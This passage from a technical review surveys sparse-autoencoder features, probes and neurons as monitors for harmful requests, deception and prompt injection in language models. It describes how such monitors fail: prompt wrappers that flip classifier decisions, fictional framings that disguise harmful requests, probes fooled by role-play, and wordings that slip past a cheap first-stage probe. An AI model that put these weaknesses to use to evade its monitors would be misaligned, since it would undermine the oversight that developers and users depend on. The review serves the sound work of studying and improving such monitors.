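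All four features were inactive in most of the examples. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. On Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, but the model kept lying about its role. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for a simple topic.

This is evidence against choosing a deception monitor by its description, and agrees with the poor results for features chosen that way in AXBENCH. But the evidence is weaker because the lie was a move in a game. The prompt told the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so bluffing was part of its role. If the model represented its answer as part of a game, a feature for real deception should not have activated. The experiment therefore can't show whether a feature failed to detect deception or was correctly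 inactive because the deception was make-believe.

The secrecy feature is also hard to interpret. The game is about secret roles, so the feature might have fired just as reliably for an honest player. A comparison with models that told the truth in the same game would have helped, but DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report one.

They had more success when they did not choose features by their descriptions. They gave a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading, and sorted its responses into trades, responses that found a trade without making it, and refusals. In plots of the features' activity, trades and refusals formed visibly separate groups. The features whose activity differed most between these two groups concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades.

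These are again topics, and they may reflect little more than the language of orders and quantities used to carry out a trade. If so, a lawful trade would look the same. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and did not test whether a classifier built on the separation would work on new prompts.

### Probes that follow the role

Role-play also causes trouble for linear probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lies and deception. Three language models answered factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who would get the answer wrong. Five of the 15 characters were fictional, including a wizard from Harry Potter and a loyal Party member from *1984*. After a person checked it, the dataset contained 8,916 answers to about 1,500 questions.

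In such a dataset, a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore also placed the true answer and the character's false answer after the same instruction, so that the instruction no longer predicted the label. Many of the probes failed, particularly on this version.

Three further tests checked what the probes had learned instead of truth. In one, the false answer was the more probable continuation. In another, it matched what a character privately believed. In the third, only the false answer followed a formatting instruction. For example, the wrong answer "[11]" used the required brackets and the correct answer "(13)" did not. Every published probe failed at least one of these tests. A new probe, trained on simple facts with some answers that broke instructions, passed all three and separated true from false answers best under role-play.

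Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs as a lie, even when a character makes it, because a false statement can mislead a user whatever the reason for it. A novelist would want characters' false statements excluded, since otherwise the probe would flag every false line of dialogue. A probe that ignores a fictional wizard's false claims fails under this definition, although a policy on fiction might require it to ignore them.

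But a probe that doesn't flag the wizard because he is following instructions hasn't detected fiction either. It would presumably also fail to flag a sales assistant whose operator had told it to lie to customers. Both cases involve a false statement made on instruction, but policies treat them differently. To separate them, a detector has to represent whether anyone is meant to believe the statement.

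Some of the best-known deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI. According to von Klinski and colleagues, a 2026 evaluation by Kretschmar and colleagues showed that these probes, too, can fail to generalise.

Deception can be easier to rank above neutral behavior outside a game, but it is still hard to detect with few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes linear probes that read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed records of another model, Gemini, using software tools. A probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the records with falsification when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the threshold allowed them on 1%. A feature-based detector would also need to be tested at low false-alarm rates. No false-alarm rates are reported for the game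 experiments on deception features.

### The same request in a different wrapper

Any comparison of a story with a plan also has to allow for the effect of wording, because a fictional frame changes the text around a request, and that alone could change which features fire. Mei and Ma (2026) measured this effect in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, using 1,000 everyday prompts and 27 dictionaries for eight language models.

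They changed each prompt in six ways that were meant to leave the request intact. Every version kept a particular phrase, and they read the features on the last token of that phrase. The overlap between the active features of the original, $A_0$, and those of a changed version, $A_v$, is

$$\frac{|A_0\cap A_v|}{|A_0\cup A_v|},$$

which is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. The examples below all start from a sentence about Maya buying tickets for a jazz concert.

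| Change | Example | Overlap | Share of active features that are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing remark | A note about bicycles, to be ignored | 0.361 | 49.0% |
| Format wrapper | "Prompt:" before the sentence | 0.381 | 49.6% |
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window | 0.383 | 46.2% |
| Instruction wrapper | A request to restate and answer | 0.394 | 45.3% |
| Punctuation | An extra comma | 0.692 | 19.8% |
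| Word substitution | "Maya" becomes "Olivia" | 0.776 | 13.3% |

If 50 features are active on each version, an overlap of 0.38 means they share about 28. So a label at the start of a prompt can replace nearly half of the features active on a phrase that hasn't changed. Changing a name in the sentence has a much smaller effect.

Some of this turnover could be noise from features that barely fire. To find effects that recur, Mei and Ma made 15 versions of each kind of change, in five groups of three. Among features that moved in at least four of the five groups and in a consistent direction, they kept up to 20 with the largest average movement. In all 27 dictionaries, these movements were larger on average for added context and wrappers than for small edits. The selected features also usually moved in the same direction on versions that the researchers had not used to choose them.

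### What the wrappers did to two safety classifiers

Mei and Ma then tested whether the changes matter for safety. They trained classifiers on SAE features to separate harmful from harmless prompts, one for Gemma 3 4B and one for Llama 3.1 8B. The data contained 900 prompts of each kind, and they set each classifier's threshold aiming to flag at most 5% of harmless prompts. They trained the classifiers only on unchanged prompts and kept the classifiers fixed while altering the test prompts.

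The classifier's AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every kind of change, but between 4.2% and 9.5% of its decisions flipped. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee stable decisions, because individual prompts can cross the threshold without much effect on the overall ranking.

Because the classifiers are linear, one can trace each change in a score exactly. If $w_f$ is the weight of feature $f$ and $\delta_f$ the change in its scaled activation, the score changes by

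$$\sum_f w_f\,\delta_f.$$

A feature therefore causes errors only if its activation changes and its weight is large enough. Suppose a prompt scores 1.0 above the threshold for "harmful". If a feature with weight 0.5 falls by 3, the score drops by 1.5 and the prompt passes as harmless. The same fall in a feature with weight 0.1 would lower the score by only 0.3 and leave the decision unchanged. This is why a wrapper can replace half of the active features without changing most decisions.

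Much of the damage came from a few features. The classifiers used 415 and 862 features, but the selected sets had median sizes of only 20 and 19. When Mei and Ma restored just these features to their original values in the classifier's input, they reversed about 72% of the errors on changed prompts. A monitor could not do this, because it receives only the wrapped request, without a plain version to compare it with.

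None of the six changes was a fictional frame. A story changes far more than a label does, so it would probably replace at least as many features, but whether it would change more of a classifier's decisions depends on which features it replaced. Someone who compared a burglary scene with a burglary plan would find many features that fired on only one of them. The results show that this alone would not be evidence that the features distinguish fiction from real plans, because a good share of them might reflect only the change of wrapper.

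### When the frame is far from the request

A fictional frame may also appear long before the text it applies to. A user might set up a crime novel in the first message and ask, several pages later, how the character gets past the lock. A standard SAE computes its features from one token's activation at a time, so it can detect the frame in the later question only if the language model has carried that information forward in a form that the SAE's dictionary represents.

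Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give each feature a memory. At token $t$, the encoder computes a sparse activation $a_{j,t}$ for feature $j$ as usual, but the decoder uses a running state $s_{j,t}$, which moves part of the way towards that activation at each token:

$$s_{j,t} = s_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\left(a_{j,t}-s_{j,t-1}\right).$$

The number $\lambda_j$, which training sets separately for each feature, determines how long the feature's state lasts. If nothing activates the feature again, its state is multiplied by $\lambda_j$ at every token. The state halves after about 7 tokens with $\lambda_j = 0.9$, about 69 with 0.99, and about 690 with 0.999, the highest value allowed.

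Slow features also gain strength slowly. At 0.999, a single activation adds only a thousandth of its strength to the state. A brief "this is for a novel" might therefore add little to the state, while several paragraphs of narrative would build up a strong signal.

The researchers trained these SAEs, with 16,384 features each, on two small language models. Most features were fast. The slowest 1% could be used to identify the current subject of a text nearly as well as features the researchers chose using subject labels.

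The test closest to a distant frame involved prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI agent in a document or web page. Luo and colleagues used records of an agent reading either an injection or harmless content, and kept only failed attacks so that a monitor couldn't detect an injection from the agent's harmful actions. They trained a linear probe at the end of the suspicious passage and applied it, unchanged, up to 350 tokens later.

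Fast features and standard SAEs gave the clearest signal at the passage itself. At later positions their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow features retained more of the signal. This doesn't prove that the standard features had lost the information, since a probe retrained at a later position might have found it in another form. But the slow features have an advantage for a monitor that has to apply one fixed rule throughout a conversation.

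Slow features also have drawbacks. Automatic descriptions predicted their activity less well than that of fast features on Gemma-2-2B (scores of 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones), so a person would find them harder to check. A slow feature that tracks a fictional frame may also stay active after the fiction ends. If the user finishes the novel and then asks about his neighbour's house, a state with a half-life of 690 tokens would still indicate fiction. Luo and colleagues, who did not test fictional frames, found that the slow features' states change when the subject of a text changes, but a move from a fictional burglary to a real one keeps the subject the same.

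### The missing test: matched stories and plans

No published study appears to have used matched pairs of stories and plans to compare how well dictionaries of different widths distinguish the two. Mei and Ma compare eight models but use only one dictionary width for each. The tests of deception features do not include matched examples in which the same false statement is a lie in one case and a line of fiction in the other.

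A fair test would need harmless pairs as well as harmful ones, to remove the effect of the wrapper. A surprise party is a convenient control, because it also involves secrecy and getting into a house unnoticed. For a feature with activation $a_f$, one could calculate

$$\Delta_f = \left[a_f(\text{burglary plan})-a_f(\text{burglary story})\right] - \left[a_f(\text{party plan})-a_f(\text{party story})\right].$$

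A feature that detects planning in general, firing at 4 on every plan and at 0 on every story, has a $\Delta_f$ of zero. A feature that fires at 4 only on the burglary plan has a $\Delta_f$ of 4, and would resolve the distinction by itself if this held over many pairs. If no single feature did this, a small set might, such as one feature for burglary and another for requests about the user's own plans.

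Templeton and colleagues already use a similar search, looking for features that are active on one set of prompts and inactive on another. Repeating the search at several widths would show whether wider dictionaries gain a feature for criminal plans, and whether the general burglary feature then stops firing on those plans, as the theory of absorption predicts.

The test would also need a third kind of prompt, which uses a story to disguise a harmful request, like the television-show jailbreak in Google DeepMind's test. If a character explains how to make methamphetamine with real amounts and temperatures, the recipe still works even though the text is fiction. A monitor that treated a fiction feature as a sign of safety would fail to flag it.

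## Training dictionaries for the policy's own domain

Most of the dictionaries in these tests were trained on general text, where forbidden requests are rare. By the frequency rule, such a dictionary might need a billion features before it had one for the misuse of an obscure substance. Researchers have tried to get finer features from smaller dictionaries, either by training on text about the relevant subject or by changing the loss so that general and specific features can coexist.

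### Safe-SAIL's four risk domains

The most direct attempt to build a dictionary for content policies comes from Alibaba and Zhejiang University. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, which they revised in April 2026, trained dictionaries on queries and responses about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. The language model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. Every dictionary had 20,480 features and kept a fixed number of them active on each token. The researchers varied that number from 20 to 2,000, mostly on the output of the MLP in layer 17. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.)

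Describing every feature in every dictionary would have cost too much, so they looked for a cheap way to predict which dictionary would have the most safety features. They had a language model rewrite queries to remove one concept while changing as little else as possible, which gave them 10,000 pairs. Let $Q_{C,i}$ be 1 if feature $k$ fires on the original query in pair $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Q_{D,i}$ be the same for the rewritten query. Over $n$ pairs, the feature's delta frequency is

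$$freq_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} Q_{C,i}\,(1-Q_{D,i}).$$

A feature's delta frequency is the share of pairs in which it fires on the original query but not on the rewritten one. If a feature fires on 40 of 100 original queries, and also fires on the rewritten query in 10 of those 40 pairs, its delta frequency is 0.30.

Weng and colleagues built two metrics for a whole dictionary from this number. The first counts the features above a threshold $t$, which they set to 0.25:

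$$L_{0,t} = \left|\{k : freq_k > t\}\right|$$

The second is the average delta frequency over all features. They write it as an area, with $F(x)$ for the share of features whose delta frequency is at most $x$:

$$I_{CDF} = \mathbb{E}(freq) = \int_0^1 (1-F(x))\,dx$$

The threshold matters because a feature can score above zero by chance. A feature that fires at random on a share $p$ of queries, regardless of the concept, has an expected delta frequency of $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. The researchers chose 0.25 because it separated their dictionaries well, but it also excludes most features of this kind. These features can still raise the average.

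To check these predictions, they then counted the safety features in each dictionary. A candidate had to fire on more than 20% of the original queries in some risk category, and more than 75% of its firings had to be on original queries. These are the results for the MLP dictionaries:

| Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Features with delta frequency above 0.25 | Average delta frequency | Safety features found | Average explanation score |
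|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 0.042 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 0.117 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 0.043 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 0.009 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0.010 | 0 | – |

Both metrics correctly identified the dictionary with 200 active features. A dictionary for the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to, had only 505 safety features at the same setting.

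### Why the best reconstruction had no safety features

A developer who chose the most accurate dictionary would have chosen the one with no safety features. Weng and colleagues explain this by how features are distributed across the activation space, where safety topics occupy a small and rarely used region. With 20 active features per token, the features cluster around a few main directions and leave little room for detail. They spread out as more features are active, and at 200 many of them represent specific safety concepts. The features overlap least at around 500, but more of them represent common concepts and fewer fall in the safety region. Beyond that point they overlap more, and each one contributes to several unrelated meanings.

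The number of active features may also be a cause. The MLP output has 2,048 dimensions, so an SAE with 2,000 active features can reconstruct almost any activation from almost any set of directions. Training then does little to make features match concepts.

Dense activity also weakens the test. When 2,000 of 20,480 features are active on each token, a feature that fired at random would fire at least once in about 95% of 30-token queries. If a single firing counts, that feature would fire on both versions of nearly every pair, and its delta frequency would be close to zero. With 200 active features, it would fire in about 25% of queries.

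Denser dictionaries did better in Kantamneni and colleagues' classification tests, so the best setting for a classifier may also differ from the best setting for a person browsing features.

### Modest descriptions and a silent feature

The explanation scores in the table are correlations between a feature's real activations and those that a language model predicts from the feature's description. The average score in the dictionary with the most safety features was 0.29, which accounts for about 9% of the variance in a feature's activity. Weng and colleagues treat scores above 0.2 as interpretable. About 80% of the descriptions written by DeepSeek-R1 met this standard, but only 43% of those written by QwQ-32B for the same features did, so some of the low scores are due to the model that wrote the descriptions.

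One of the researchers' case studies shows how a well-described feature can fail. They asked the language model 50 times about the main function of each of 20 pornographic websites, and recorded the activations of three features with unusually good descriptions. On most of the sites, the features were active and the model identified the site as pornographic. On onlyfans.com, the model was just as confident, but all three features were barely active.

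The researchers suggest that the model may have relied on features they weren't watching, or may associate the site only weakly with explicit content. The first explanation would fit absorption if a site this famous has its own feature, but nobody appears to have checked whether it does.

Two of the three features mainly follow patterns in web addresses. The description of one of them covers both numbers common in the names of Chinese adult sites and programming syntax. The third feature was the most reliable because it mostly did not activate on 20 addresses that the researchers invented to imitate pornographic sites.

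Weng and colleagues also tested whether safety features influence the model. Amplifying one pornography feature raised the share of unsafe responses from 22% to 74%. However, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 50% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the intervention changed much more than that feature.

### Removing a concept or changing its legitimacy

Safe-SAIL's pairs are easier to tell apart than the pairs a policy must distinguish. In one "terror" example, the original text advertises a shooting game in which terrorist organisations have seized a military camp, and the rewritten text replaces the organisations with "enemy forces". In a "violence" example, police shoot a man dead in the original news report and injure him in the rewritten one. A typical policy would allow all four texts, so a feature that separates these pairs has detected a topic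 or a word rather than a policy violation.

An overview of methamphetamine and a recipe for it both contain the concept of the drug. A feature that fires whenever the drug comes up would have a delta frequency of 1 on pairs that remove the drug, and 0 on pairs that turn an overview into a recipe. The same formula would work for policy distinctions if $Q_C$ stood for the forbidden request and $Q_D$ for a permitted request about the same thing. Weng and colleagues could run this test on their existing dictionaries to see how many of their 1,758 published safety features respond to more than the subject of a request.

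Their experiments also don't show how much the domain data helped. They didn't train a matching dictionary on general text, and they kept the width at 20,480 throughout, so the counts can't separate the effect of the training text from that of width.

### Nesting small dictionaries inside large ones

Matryoshka SAEs change the loss instead of the data. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) present the method in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* and designed it to reduce splitting and absorption.

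Their main dictionary has 65,536 features in a fixed order. For each activation, the encoder computes the strengths of all the features once. The decoder then rebuilds the activation five times, using only the first 2,048 features, then the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all of them. Training minimises the sum of the five errors:

$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \left\|\mathbf{x} - \Big(\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\Big)\right\|_2^2$$

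Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of five sizes. The formula omits a further term that helps keep features from dying. Every reconstruction uses the first 2,048 features, and one uses only those, which favours general concepts. The last 34,816 features are used only in the final reconstruction, so they can specialise.

The sarin example shows why this discourages absorption. Let the inner dictionary contain only the "dangerous substance" feature and the full dictionary both features. On a sarin token, the activation is $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$ and the general feature fires at $1-\delta$. The full reconstruction is exact for any $\delta$, as before. But the inner one is only $(1-\delta)\mathbf{g}$, and its squared error is

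$$\|\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}-(1-\delta)\mathbf{g}\|^2 = 1+\delta^2.$$

Absorption therefore increases the error by $\delta^2$ and reduces the sparsity penalty by $\lambda\delta$, if the penalty is the sum of feature strengths, counted once. The total loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the general feature fires at 0.95 on sarin, whereas in an ordinary SAE it would fall to zero.

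The remaining error of 1 comes from the missing sarin direction. The inner dictionary can reduce this error by mixing a little of that direction into the general feature, which is why Matryoshka SAEs are more prone to hedging.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with six other types of SAE. With 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, against 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one feature per letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. In k-sparse probing on 35 tasks, such as recognising a person's profession from a biography, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every level of sparsity and beat all the other types when few features were active.

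These gains came with less accurate reconstruction, as the Matryoshka dictionary explained 70% of the variance and the BatchTopK dictionary 72%. Training also took about 50% longer. On most measures, Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved as the width rose from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other types often got worse. This makes them a better choice for anyone who needs a wide dictionary to cover rare substances but also wants a reliable general feature.

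Matryoshka dictionaries may be less likely to produce a single feature for a forbidden combination. Bussmann and colleagues consider it a success that their dictionaries have fewer composite features, such as one for "red triangle" in place of separate features for the colour and the shape. A feature for drug recipes would also be a composite, so a Matryoshka dictionary would more probably represent the drug, the quantities and the instructions separately, and a monitor would have to combine them. The nesting also sorts concepts by how much they help to reconstruct activations, which doesn't favour a feature for whether a request is legitimate.

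### Searching the training text for rare concepts

If a concept is too rare in general text to get a feature, a developer can train the dictionary on text where the concept is more common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start with a small sample of text on a subject and use it to search a large corpus for related passages. They then continue training a general dictionary on those passages. In their physics experiment, a sample of 9,200 tokens yielded 13.9 million tokens of training text.

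Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially when the test text differed in kind from the sample. Training repeatedly on the sample itself improved results on similar text but worsened them on other physics text, probably because the dictionary learned the sample's format. A company that trained a dictionary on a few hundred of its own policy examples could expect the same problem.

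To see which words the dictionary covered, the researchers listed the ten words that each feature most promotes in the language model's output. Rare words in physics papers appeared on these lists far more often after the dictionary was trained on the physics passages than after it was trained further on general text. The results for toxic language were similar.

Even within a subject, ordinary training favours whatever is common. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a "tilted" loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the dictionary reconstructs worst:

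$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,L_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$. If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 4, the ordinary average is 2. The tilted loss is 3.0 with $t = 1$ and 3.9 with $t = 10$, and it approaches the worst loss, 4, as $t$ grows. In their experiments, a large tilt further increased the coverage of rare words and made features fire more broadly. The researchers describe this as giving up some precision for better recall. This tradeoff suits a first filter for dangerous requests, but it does little to help a developer who wants a feature not to fire on legitimate ones.

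They also tested whether specialised features help separate two properties that coincide in the training data. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it mostly learned gender. They then removed the features that carried gender and tested the classifier on all four combinations of profession and gender. Accuracy on the worst group was 24.4% before the edit, 76.0% after the edit with a general dictionary, and 88.5% with a specialised one.

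However, retraining the classifier after the edit raised these last two figures to 89.0% and 89.5%, removing almost all of the advantage. Specialisation mattered more when the dictionary was narrow. With one-eighth of the features, the general dictionary reached only 57.1% after retraining, while the specialised one reached 88.5%, so in this case training on text from the right domain made up for the reduced width.

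Searching can't create examples that the corpus lacks. Suppose the misuse of some substance comes up once in a billion tokens, and a search keeps the most relevant thousandth of the corpus without losing any of these passages. The concept now comes up once in a million tokens, so by the frequency rule a dictionary of about a million alive features might include it. But if the original corpus had ten billion tokens, the search would find only ten examples, which is probably too few to learn from. A developer would have to write or generate more.

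### Dictionaries for medicine and chemistry

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, took specialisation further by training dictionaries only on medical text. They trained on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 questions and answers, mostly from medical entrance exams. On medical text, their dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries with similar sparsity. A linear map could also predict less of the remaining error, which suggests that the medical dictionaries missed fewer simple directions.

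The published examples suggest what general dictionaries lack. The medical features include ones for infectious mononucleosis, the hair cells of the inner ear, and a test that tells bacterial species apart. The Gemma Scope features listed for comparison include ones for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get". These are selected examples, though, and some of the medical features are also tied to particular words. One fires on "prolapse" whether the text concerns a heart valve or the uterus.

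A dictionary confined to one domain is of little use for the rest of a model's traffic, and further training on a domain can damage a general dictionary. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid both problems by leaving the general dictionary unchanged and training a small second SAE to predict its error:

$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}, \qquad \mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}}+\hat{\mathbf{e}}$$

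The second SAE takes the same activation $\mathbf{x}$ as input but predicts $\mathbf{e}$, the part that the first SAE failed to reconstruct. It has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing when none of its features fires. In the main experiments, it had 1,024 features, with about five active per token.

One of the domains was chemistry. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B. In the table, "added features" are new features that the researchers trained inside the old dictionary while keeping its existing features fixed.

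| Method | Variance explained, general text | Variance explained, chemistry | Active features, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| General dictionary | 71.9% | 57.1% | 47 |
| Second SAE | 71.9% | 71.6% | 52 |
| Added features | 71.4% | 72.6% | 56 |
| Further training of the whole dictionary | 44.8% | 83.7% | 50 |

The general dictionary failed to explain 43% of the variance in chemistry text. The second SAE recovered about a third of that, so chemistry text was reconstructed as well as general text. Training the whole dictionary on chemistry gave the best reconstruction of chemistry text but ruined reconstruction of all other text.

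To check that the new features weren't copies, Koriagin and colleagues looked up the closest features in the old, general dictionary. The closest to "oxygen in chemical contexts" concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and risk, and the closest to "hydrogen chemistry" concerned personal relationships. That dictionary therefore seems to have had no good feature for some ordinary chemistry, let alone for its misuse.

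The method trains a second SAE on the first one's reconstruction error, so it can only add what the first dictionary leaves out. It can't repair absorption, because absorption leaves no reconstruction error to learn from.

The new medical and chemical features also represent topics, as expected from training without labels. Bricken et al. and Google DeepMind tested such training on labelled harmful and harmless prompts and found that it helped only partly. Better reconstruction of a domain is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary separates the domain's permitted content from its forbidden content.

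### Reading the model's own neurons

All these methods assume that people need a trained dictionary to read a language model's activity. Several researchers challenged this in 2026 by studying neurons, the hidden units inside each MLP. On each token, a neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do.

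*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further. It argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A companion Goodfire paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the hypothesis with measurements of how sparse and predictable neurons are.

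Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme reached a similar conclusion in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

If this is right, neurons avoid several faults of dictionaries. They are part of the model, so they don't change with the seed of an SAE, and no SAE sparsity penalty has pushed them towards absorption. But a neuron with one clear function may still fire both on text that a policy prohibits and on text that it allows. Shone and Dunlap's example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John". It does so for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's contribution is easy to describe, but a monitor for hacking couldn't use it alone.

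The most relevant test is in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), where an AI agent or a simple search chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them and their effects on the output, but no labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That looks better than the AXBENCH result, where SAE features chosen by description did much worse than word counts. The comparison is loose, though, because AXBENCH's word-count method used labels.

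Detecting harmful text is also easier than separating it from legitimate text about the same subject. If separating them depends on a combination of neurons, that combination may be harder to read in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The share of neurons needed fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

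## What monitors in use rely on

The best-documented monitor that runs on SAE features detects personal information rather than harmful requests. Rakuten, an internet company with more than 44 million monthly users in Japan, deployed it in 2025 to screen the messages people send to its AI agents. The monitors that Anthropic and Google describe for weapons content and cyberattacks use probes and language models instead of SAE features.

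### Personal information at Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a research post from October 2025, describes how the two companies built the monitor. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and Rakuten is its customer, so Goodfire had an interest in a good result, but the post reports that a conventional method did as well or better.

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from its messages before they reached outside model providers. The monitor had to label individual tokens so that Rakuten could cut out a phone number and keep the rest of the message. It also had to work in English and Japanese, miss as little personal information as possible, and cost little enough to run on every message. To protect customers' privacy, Goodfire trained the monitor on synthetic messages and used real ones only for testing.

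The monitor runs a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main one, only to obtain the small model's activations. An SAE with 32,768 features converts the activations after layer 12 into feature strengths. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then labels each token as one of the four kinds of personal information or as none of them.

On real messages, this classifier had higher recall than every probe on raw activations that Goodfire tried, including attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. The simpler probes lost much more of their recall when moved from synthetic to real data. But DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task, tied with the SAE classifier when a prediction had to match the exact boundaries of a name or address, and beat it when covering half of the item was enough.

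The SAE classifier had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the personal information. Larger models performed about as well as the classifier when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a page for prospective customers, gives the range as 15 to 500 times. The saving comes from reading a small model's activations, so a probe on raw activations would save about as much.

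Personal information is easier to detect than harmful intent because the evidence is usually in the text itself. An email address looks the same regardless of who writes it or why. Some cases need context, such as "Honda", which can be a person or a carmaker, but a few neighbouring words usually show which is meant. Mistakes may also do less harm, since a false alarm at Rakuten removes a name from a message, while one in a weapons monitor can block a toxicologist's question.

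The case also does not show that a small set of features is enough, because the random forest could use every feature in the dictionary. Goodfire says the features the forest relied on were very interpretable, but did not publish those results.

### Why features did better there

The result surprised Goodfire, which knew of the earlier comparisons that favoured linear probes. It suggests several explanations:

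- The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier tests.
- The dictionary was only eight times as wide as the activations, which may have limited feature splitting.
- The classifier labelled tokens instead of whole prompts.
- Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

The SAE classifier had no advantage on English-only text in the synthetic tests, which fits the last explanation. The comparison between languages is loose because Goodfire used different dictionaries for it. But when Goodfire deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, features generally did better than raw activations, even in English. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no such benefit on average across their datasets.

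Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, gave a simpler explanation in Latent Space's February 2026 podcast interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, attributing much of the success to noisy data. Goodfire had also tried SAE classifiers for hallucinations and harmful intent, among other things, and in many cases probes on raw activations had done better. This is more believable than a favourable result would be, because Goodfire would presumably prefer to report the opposite.

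### Anthropic's cheap monitors

Screening every request with a separate language model is expensive. For example, using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In a 2025 study of bioweapons prompts, Cunningham and colleagues looked for cheaper monitors that reuse activations the main model has already computed.

Their best linear probes performed at least as well as a separate classifier about 2% of the main model's size and needed almost no extra compute. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier they tested, which was 0.6% of the main model's size. Retraining only the main model's last layer took more compute than a probe but performed about as well as a classifier a quarter of the main model's size.

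The researchers also tested a two-stage design, in which a cheap monitor scores every prompt and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per prompt, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $f$ of harmless prompts, the average cost is

$$c_1 + f\,c_2.$$

Suppose the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, and the second classifier uses as much as the main model. If the probe sends 5% of prompts to the classifier, screening adds 5.1% to the main model's compute, compared with 100% if the classifier ran on every prompt.

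In the tests, the two-stage design reduced computing costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. It was sometimes slightly more accurate than the strong classifier alone, because the probe filtered out harmless prompts that the strong classifier would have flagged. But nobody had attacked these monitors directly. If an attacker finds a wording that keeps the probe's score low, the prompt never reaches the strong classifier.

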